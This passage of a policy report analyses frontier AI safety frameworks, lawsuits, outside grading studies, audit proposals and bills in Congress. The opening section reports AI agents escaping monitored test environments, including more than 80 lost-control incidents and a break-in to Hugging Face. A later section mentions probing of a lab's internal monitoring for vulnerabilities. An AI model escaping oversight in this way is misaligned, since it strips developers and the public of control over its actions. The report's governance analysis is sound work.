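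California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. His office added that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Cheng reported that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (*Rob Bonta*, 2026).

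California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure, monitored environments while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and obstructed his investigation by withholding details of other incidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

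OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office.

The older laws suit this case better in some ways. Bonta does not have to show that the hack was a critical safety incident or that OpenAI broke its designated framework. He can also ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework. But the fines he seeks are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be much higher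 if the court counted a violation for every customer whom OpenAI misled.

Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, but some have also sued under the unfair competition law. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, citing the July escape and later incidents (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). If either suit succeeds, companies could face court orders over their safety practices even if they have followed the frameworks they wrote for SB 53.

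## How outside researchers have graded the frameworks

California's law does not require audits, but several groups of researchers have graded the companies from public documents. Most of the grades are low. Some studies grade what a framework commits a company to, while others grade how much a company has disclosed about its conduct. Public documents can rarely show whether companies keep their promises, which is what readers mostly want to know.

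### Grading the text

The most detailed study comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Each framework gets between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise scores higher than wording such as "we may consider".

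Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what is necessary. A more useful comparison is with the 54% that a framework would score if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. Most companies could therefore promise far more by adopting what others have already written. However, 16 of the 65 best answers came from companies outside the leading five, which may be under less pressure to do what they write.

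Governance had the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the score for the best existing answers (75%). Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies have examples to copy. Risk analysis is harder because some of the methods may not exist yet. No company stated its maximum acceptable risk in terms of probability and severity, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

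METR compares the same twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* without scoring them. It records which policies contain each of nine elements. In the December 2025 edition, all twelve contain something about accountability, but only eight set conditions for halting development. The two studies are compatible, since a company can have an accountability section and still score badly on its contents.

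Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, reached a harsher conclusion about version 2 of OpenAI's framework. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do, to separate provisions that "request" an action, which someone can work around, from those that "demand" it, which no one can. They found that the framework requests evaluations in only a few of 24 categories of AI risk and demands none, partly because the chief executive can bypass the Safety Advisory Group.

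Coggins and colleagues are right about the chief executive's powers, but no voluntary policy could pass their test. They argue in part that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is equally true of every other company's. They acknowledge that they did not systematically analyse how the framework interacts with regulation, which can make a written promise binding.

### How one clause gets its score

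One criterion in Stelling and colleagues' study is whether a company will pause development or deployment when it can't show that its safeguards are good enough. The company should also explain how it would pause before the risk becomes unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

OpenAI's halt clause, which later became the centre of the dispute over Astra, scored 50%. The scorers called it a clear statement but found three weaknesses:

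- OpenAI has to specify safeguards for a Critical model, but does not have to show that they work.
- The halt begins only once a model has crossed the threshold, by which time it may already be dangerous.
- OpenAI describes no process for withdrawing a released model.

A more generous grader could defend 75%, because a pause in deployment counts under the criterion and OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development for models that it only forecasts will become Critical, which partly answers the second complaint. A stricter grader might follow the reasoning of Coggins and colleagues, conclude that a promise the chief executive can override is barely binding, and give 10%.

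This criterion counts for 3.25% of the overall score (20% of a group that makes up 65% of the risk analysis heading, which is a quarter of the total). Raising OpenAI's grade on the clause from 50% to 75% would add 0.8 points to its total, and lowering it to 10% would subtract 1.3. A more generous reading of this one clause would therefore almost close OpenAI's one-point gap with Anthropic, but no reading of it could explain the 25 points between OpenAI and Cohere.

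Anthropic, Meta and xAI also all received the same 50%, the highest score any company got, for very different promises. xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, and METR does not count xAI among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

The scorers' written reasons are more informative than the number. Their first complaint anticipated the argument over Astra's unpublished safeguard standard.

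### Grading disclosure and conduct

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the promises that sixteen companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. These cover dangerous capabilities as well as watermarking, privacy and research on social problems. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

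Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 76% of them. This is only moderate agreement for yes-or-no questions, since random guesses would match about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as a promise to protect children, and settled the differences by discussion.

The average score for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies with no audio or image models to watermark got full marks. The lowest average was for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives that average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds, so the average of all sixteen cannot exceed 21%.

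The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of these assessments. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The evidence included frameworks, test results, safety incidents and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute published only the average grades. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

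The table compares the companies that appear in at least two of the three studies. The middle column is the index's grade for safety frameworks alone.

| Company | Text of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety frameworks (Future of Life Institute) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 67% |
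| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 77% (Google) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | D | Did not sign |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | 43% |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in every column, which makes their lead more credible than if it rested on one study. Google and Microsoft do much better on disclosure than on the text of their frameworks. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in the first column because it makes more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary wording.

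The institute's framework grades also depend on more than the text of the frameworks. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Z.ai have not published frameworks, yet each received a D-, one step below xAI, which has published one. The institute says the two Chinese companies' grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But Anthropic's overall grade was still C+, the same as in December, before it withdrew its pause commitment. The overall grade is an average over 37 indicators, so it can hide the change that matters most to a particular reader.

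### Why outsiders can rarely judge adherence

Outsiders can check whether a company has published what it promised. Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), that promised at Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so. Outsiders could also see that xAI had missed its deadline in May 2025, and could compare Grok Code Fast 1's published score with xAI's limit.

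Most promises in a framework concern work inside the company. Suppose a developer promises to test its best model every six months and publishes results in January and October. It may have skipped a round, which would be a breach, or it may have run one in July without publishing it, which would not. The public record looks the same in both cases. Outsiders learned from Anthropic itself that it had finished a round of tests three days late in 2024.

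Wang and colleagues score missing evidence as zero, so a company that guards its model weights well but keeps the details secret gets the same score as one that does nothing. The researchers acknowledge this and note that companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. They think, reasonably, that companies that make public promises should show how they keep them. But because the scores measure disclosure, they can't be used to determine whether companies kept their commitments.

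Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card as an example of a company not following through, since xAI's framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. But the framework probably did not apply to Grok 4, because the draft at the time covered only future models not yet in development.

Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could score well for defining a threshold but still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. Judging whether a threshold is too high takes internal evidence, like the kind METR had when a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

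### Objections to the grades

One objection is that the criteria reflect the graders' own views. The equal weights in Stelling and colleagues' study are a choice that affects the ranking. If identifying and analysing risks counted double, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 32% to 31%. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. One of the Future of Life Institute's seven experts founded Encode, whose general counsel has publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

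Graders can best answer objections by publishing their reasoning. Stelling and colleagues published quotations and an explanation for each of their 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can change a score or a weight and recalculate. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much one expert's views affected the average.

Companies might also object that detailed promises attract criticism, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.3-Codex. Grading the text gives them a reason to be specific anyway, since vague wording immediately lowers a company's score. It is uncertain whether companies care enough about their scores to risk more criticism. They pay some attention, since five of them answered the institute's survey for the first time in 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

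The scores go out of date, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. The institute's cut-off came four weeks before xAI's framework without numeric limits took effect, and a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 has since replaced. Version 3.0 could score lower on pausing and higher on letting outside reviewers publish criticism, so it is unclear whether the overall score would rise or fall.

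Stelling and colleagues rescored xAI and Google DeepMind when the companies changed their frameworks during the study. Both lost points on several criteria. Google DeepMind, for example, had named three internal councils in version 2.0 and replaced them in version 3.0 with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Yet the researchers still praise the company for those councils in their summary. Keeping the grades current for twelve companies on 65 criteria takes a lot of work, and Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

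## Proposals for someone other than the company to decide

Outside graders rarely see the evidence they would need to judge whether a company follows its framework, and a company can ignore a bad grade. Several proposals would give outsiders more access, more power or both. They would move one or more of three decisions out of the company:

- whether a model has reached a threshold
- whether the company followed its framework
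- whether a revision to the framework may stand

The outsider's power also varies. An outsider with the power to comment can publish an opinion, which the company may disregard. One with the power to certify issues a formal finding that customers, insurers or a government can rely on. One with the power to block can stop a release or a training run. METR had only the power to comment when it reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports.

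### Third-party compliance reviews

In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether a company has followed its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could commission one. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. A company with a very weak framework could therefore pass a compliance review easily.

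They considered six kinds of reviewer and found that none had all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review. The other candidates were consultancies, law firms, security auditors and firms that audit everyday uses of AI. A company could combine two kinds, for example by having an accounting firm subcontract work to an evaluation organisation.

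The reviewer could start with organisation charts and published policies, then read internal reports, interview staff and inspect the company's monitoring systems and code. To make the framework testable, the reviewer could turn each promise into a control, a specific measure that is either in place or not. Suppose a company promises to test every frontier model before release. The reviewer would list the year's frontier releases and look for a dated test report on each. It would have to decide whether a model like GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model, and if the company said it didn't, the company would have to explain why.

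Homewood and colleagues suggest three versions of the review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Policies and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also operational and technical evidence |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
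| If the company fails | Nothing has to wait | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version has little value for outsiders, because a company that failed badly could still truthfully announce that it had been reviewed. The other two are much better, but the reviewer could certify compliance but not block anything, so any delay after a failure would be the company's own decision.

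Reviews might still change how companies behave. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. Credible reviews would also give companies better evidence about their competitors' internal practices, which they now have to guess at. This evidence matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development depend partly on strong evidence about other companies' safeguards, and OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if a competitor's are weaker.

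Vague commitments can reduce a review to a formality, because almost any conduct complies with them. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the commitments that were too vague to test, so that the company can tighten them in the next version. Staff may also withhold information from reviewers. Anonymous interviews can reduce the fear of retaliation, but they do not remove the legal risk. A review could show that the company knew about a danger and did nothing, which might help someone prove negligence.

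### Audits and the bodies that would license auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit that would cover the whole company, including models that only staff use and the way executives make safety decisions. Auditors would use confidential information to verify the company's safety and security claims, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They could therefore report that a company had followed its own policies but that those policies were poor.

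Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers should have in it. Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could be sure that the company had not deceived it about anything important.

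The levels are useful because two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Suppose two auditors both find that a model is below a biology threshold. One ran the company's own tests on a version the company supplied. The other chose its own tests, read the training records and interviewed the people who built the model. If the findings came without levels, a reader might give them equal weight.

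Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, an audit of an ordinary model might expire when the company starts selling a Pro version.

They expect private firms and non-profits to do most of this work, so someone has to oversee the auditors. They propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A law could give a licensed verifier of this kind more than the power to comment by making its certificate a condition of releasing a model.

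The case for licensing private verifiers is that competing firms can update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. But developers may choose whichever verifier is most lenient, so licensing only works if verifiers fear losing their licence more than losing a client.

Experience so far is limited. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a pilot audit. Five days after METR questioned Anthropic's earlier finding, Anthropic announced that it had met its automated research threshold, though METR may not have caused the change. OpenAI announced its own pilot only in mid-November.

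The largest test of outside auditing may come from a voluntary agreement. Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord on 29 September, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported that on 3 December they agreed on dates for four of its goals. Each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By the end of January, each must also write internal control standards and set up an independent committee to review whether the company is keeping to the accord.

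The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the control standards are due. An article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), adds that nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" the new controls must monitor. It is also unclear how independent the committees will be. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) refers to board reviews, which suggests that company directors may do the reviewing. The accord sets no penalty for missing a date.

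### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

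The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version in July with four other members, taking the parts on frontier models from a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The July bill required risk-management frameworks and independent audits. It still aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

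Under the revised FRONTIER Act, independent verification organisations would evaluate developers, and there would be no binding federal safety standards. The main decision a company would no longer make is whether it has followed its framework. The government could also overrule a company that wanted to release a dangerous model. But the company would still write its own thresholds and could revise them.

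Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted the law to require it, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. His bill also relies on independent verification organisations for the testing. At least for releases, it moves the first decision almost completely out of the company, because a developer's own finding that a model is safe enough would no longer be sufficient. The developer could rewrite its framework, but the regulator would not have to approve a release on that basis.

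The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against other people.

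This draft would give the government a role in all three decisions. Government evaluators would help judge whether a model is too dangerous, using the government's standards, and a company could not lower those standards by editing its framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests some models, could also make companies keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

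The draft's main weakness is its schedule. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028.

### A limit that developers would agree among themselves

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers agree on limits to how capable their systems become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

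Their suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always narrows the next token to two equally likely options has a perplexity of 2, and better predictors score lower. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had argued eight days earlier that developers could use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

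A single number is attractive because so many thresholds depend on words like "substantially". It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that could help its competitors.

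A shared limit would also change who controls revisions. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework alone, but it could not honestly loosen a limit it had agreed with Anthropic and Google without their agreement. No such limit exists yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism fairly describes the current text but is too harsh on the idea.

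Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is an incomplete measure and easy to game. A base model's loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. The Rupture Brief gives an example from Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities, but a limit based on loss alone would treat them as equals because their losses are almost the same, at about 0.904.

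Kaplan also warned that limiting the first stage of training would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Each company measures loss on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. Suppose the agreed minimum is 0.70 and a company's new model scores 0.68. If the company adds unusually messy code to its test set, the score might rise to 0.71 even though the model has not changed. An outside auditor with a fixed, secret test set could prevent that, and Kaplan mentioned evaluators embedded in companies.

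Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence of how much progress a limit would miss. Ivanov compared published reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, and found that their capabilities still improved 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the best models gained 10 points a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would still gain about 5. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models, and companies facing a real limit would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving. Halving the pace would still be a large effect, but the limit could not be the "stopping point" that Pachocki wants.

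Lawmakers face the same difficulty. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that many governments' rules assumed AI would become more capable through larger training runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before answering.

### Who would hold which power

In this table, "company" means that the developer would keep the decision.

| Proposal | Has the model reached a threshold? | Did the company follow its framework? | May a revision stand? |
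|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Company | Reviewer certifies | Company |
| Frontier AI audit | Auditor certifies the company's claims | Auditor certifies | Auditor may comment |
| White House accord | Auditor comments | A committee comments on compliance with the accord | Company |
| FRONTIER Act | Government can block a dangerous model | Private verifiers certify | Company |
| MONITOR Act | Government can block by refusing approval | Company, unless the regulator makes this a condition of approval | Company, but the regulator can ignore the new text |
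| SAFE AI Act | Government can block | Government can block a model that fails its own standards | Government sets the minimum |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Each developer measures itself | Nobody named | Developers jointly |

The last column, power over revisions, has the fewest entries, even though Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment and xAI's deletion of its numeric limits were both revisions. Giving an outsider this power is hard to justify while frameworks are voluntary, because a company that could never withdraw a promise would make fewer promises. The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by setting a minimum that does not depend on what the company promised.

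### GPT-5.3-Codex under a reviewer and under a regulator

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex involved two of these decisions: whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for a High model without long-range autonomy, and whether this model had such autonomy.

If OpenAI had commissioned the more ambitious kind of compliance review in October 2025, six months after adopting the framework, the accountants would have turned the table of safeguards into a list of controls. For the cybersecurity row, they would have had to write down when the misalignment safeguards were due, and they would have found two possible answers. They could have asked OpenAI for drafts or minutes from April 2025 to establish what it meant, and checked whether it had written misalignment reports for the models it already rated High in biology.

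If the records supported OpenAI, the reviewer would have recommended clearer wording, and the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about in February. If the records did not settle the question, the reviewer could have reported that it could not determine compliance. In both cases, OpenAI would have had four months to fix the clause before it mattered. The best argument for regular reviews is that an ambiguity is much easier to resolve when no release depends on it.

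A review in April 2026 would have been less useful because it would have come two months after the release. The reviewer might have found a breach, but the more ambitious version makes only the overall result public. A company can be mostly compliant while breaking an important rule, so the public could have learned that OpenAI had passed but nothing about the clause.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have tested GPT-5.3-Codex before OpenAI's staff used it widely. They would have applied the government's standard, so the meaning of OpenAI's clause would hardly have mattered. CAISI did test the model, but in February it could only share its findings. With the power to block its use, CAISI could have told OpenAI to keep the model from most staff until the company added safeguards or produced better evidence about autonomy.

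The regulator would still have lacked a reliable test of long-range autonomy, because nobody had one. It would have had to decide who bears the risk of not knowing. A standard that put that burden on the developer would have required the safeguards. The MONITOR Act might have helped less, because it requires approval before release and OpenAI's staff were already using early versions before then. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would probably have had to interpret the clause, much as in a compliance review, while the government kept its power to block in reserve.

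### Objections to outside decisions

Critics of private auditing often start by pointing out that a reviewer that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues note that this pressure may be worst for small firms, which depend more on each client. But many of the people who understand frontier models best work for small organisations. A large accounting firm could afford to lose OpenAI as a client, but it would have more trouble spotting a bad argument about a model's autonomy.

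The need for a good reputation partly offsets an auditor's incentive to please the company that pays it, and a company can limit the conflict by choosing a reviewer that sells it nothing else. Brundage and colleagues want stronger protections, including public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor. They also call for new ways of paying auditors, such as a common fund that developers contribute to and another body uses to hire and assign auditors. Government evaluators have no client to lose, but they work for politicians who may have their own reasons to speed up or hold back a release.

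Leaks by outside reviewers are a more practical worry. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A leak of model weights or training methods could be much more damaging than most of those. Banks and defence contractors manage the same problem by making reviewers read documents in secure rooms, logging every file they open and giving each person access to only part of the material. Compliance reviewers will rarely need the weights. Reviewers who test models for dangerous abilities need deeper access, so the security objection is strongest against the most useful audits.

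Auditing expertise will be scarce for some time. METR already reviews Anthropic's reports and takes part in OpenAI's pilot, and under the White House accord six companies are looking for auditors in the same month. If auditors can't keep up, they may sign off on work they have barely examined.

Delay is a serious drawback of outside review when companies release models so often. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, so a 30-day review that began on the day GPT-5.3-Codex was ready would have ended after its successor came out. Reviewers can avoid some of this delay by checking things that change slowly, such as governance, once a year and examining a model only when something important changes. Evaluators who already work inside the company can also start before training ends. But under any schedule, a reviewer who can block a release will sometimes hold up a model that turns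 out to be safe.

Regulators know less than developers and probably always will. This objection matters less if the developer has to prove its case, because the regulator can then reject an inadequate argument without designing a better test itself. The regulator still needs enough skilled staff to recognise a bad argument. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a requirement to pass government review before release is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep up with every frontier model. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch.
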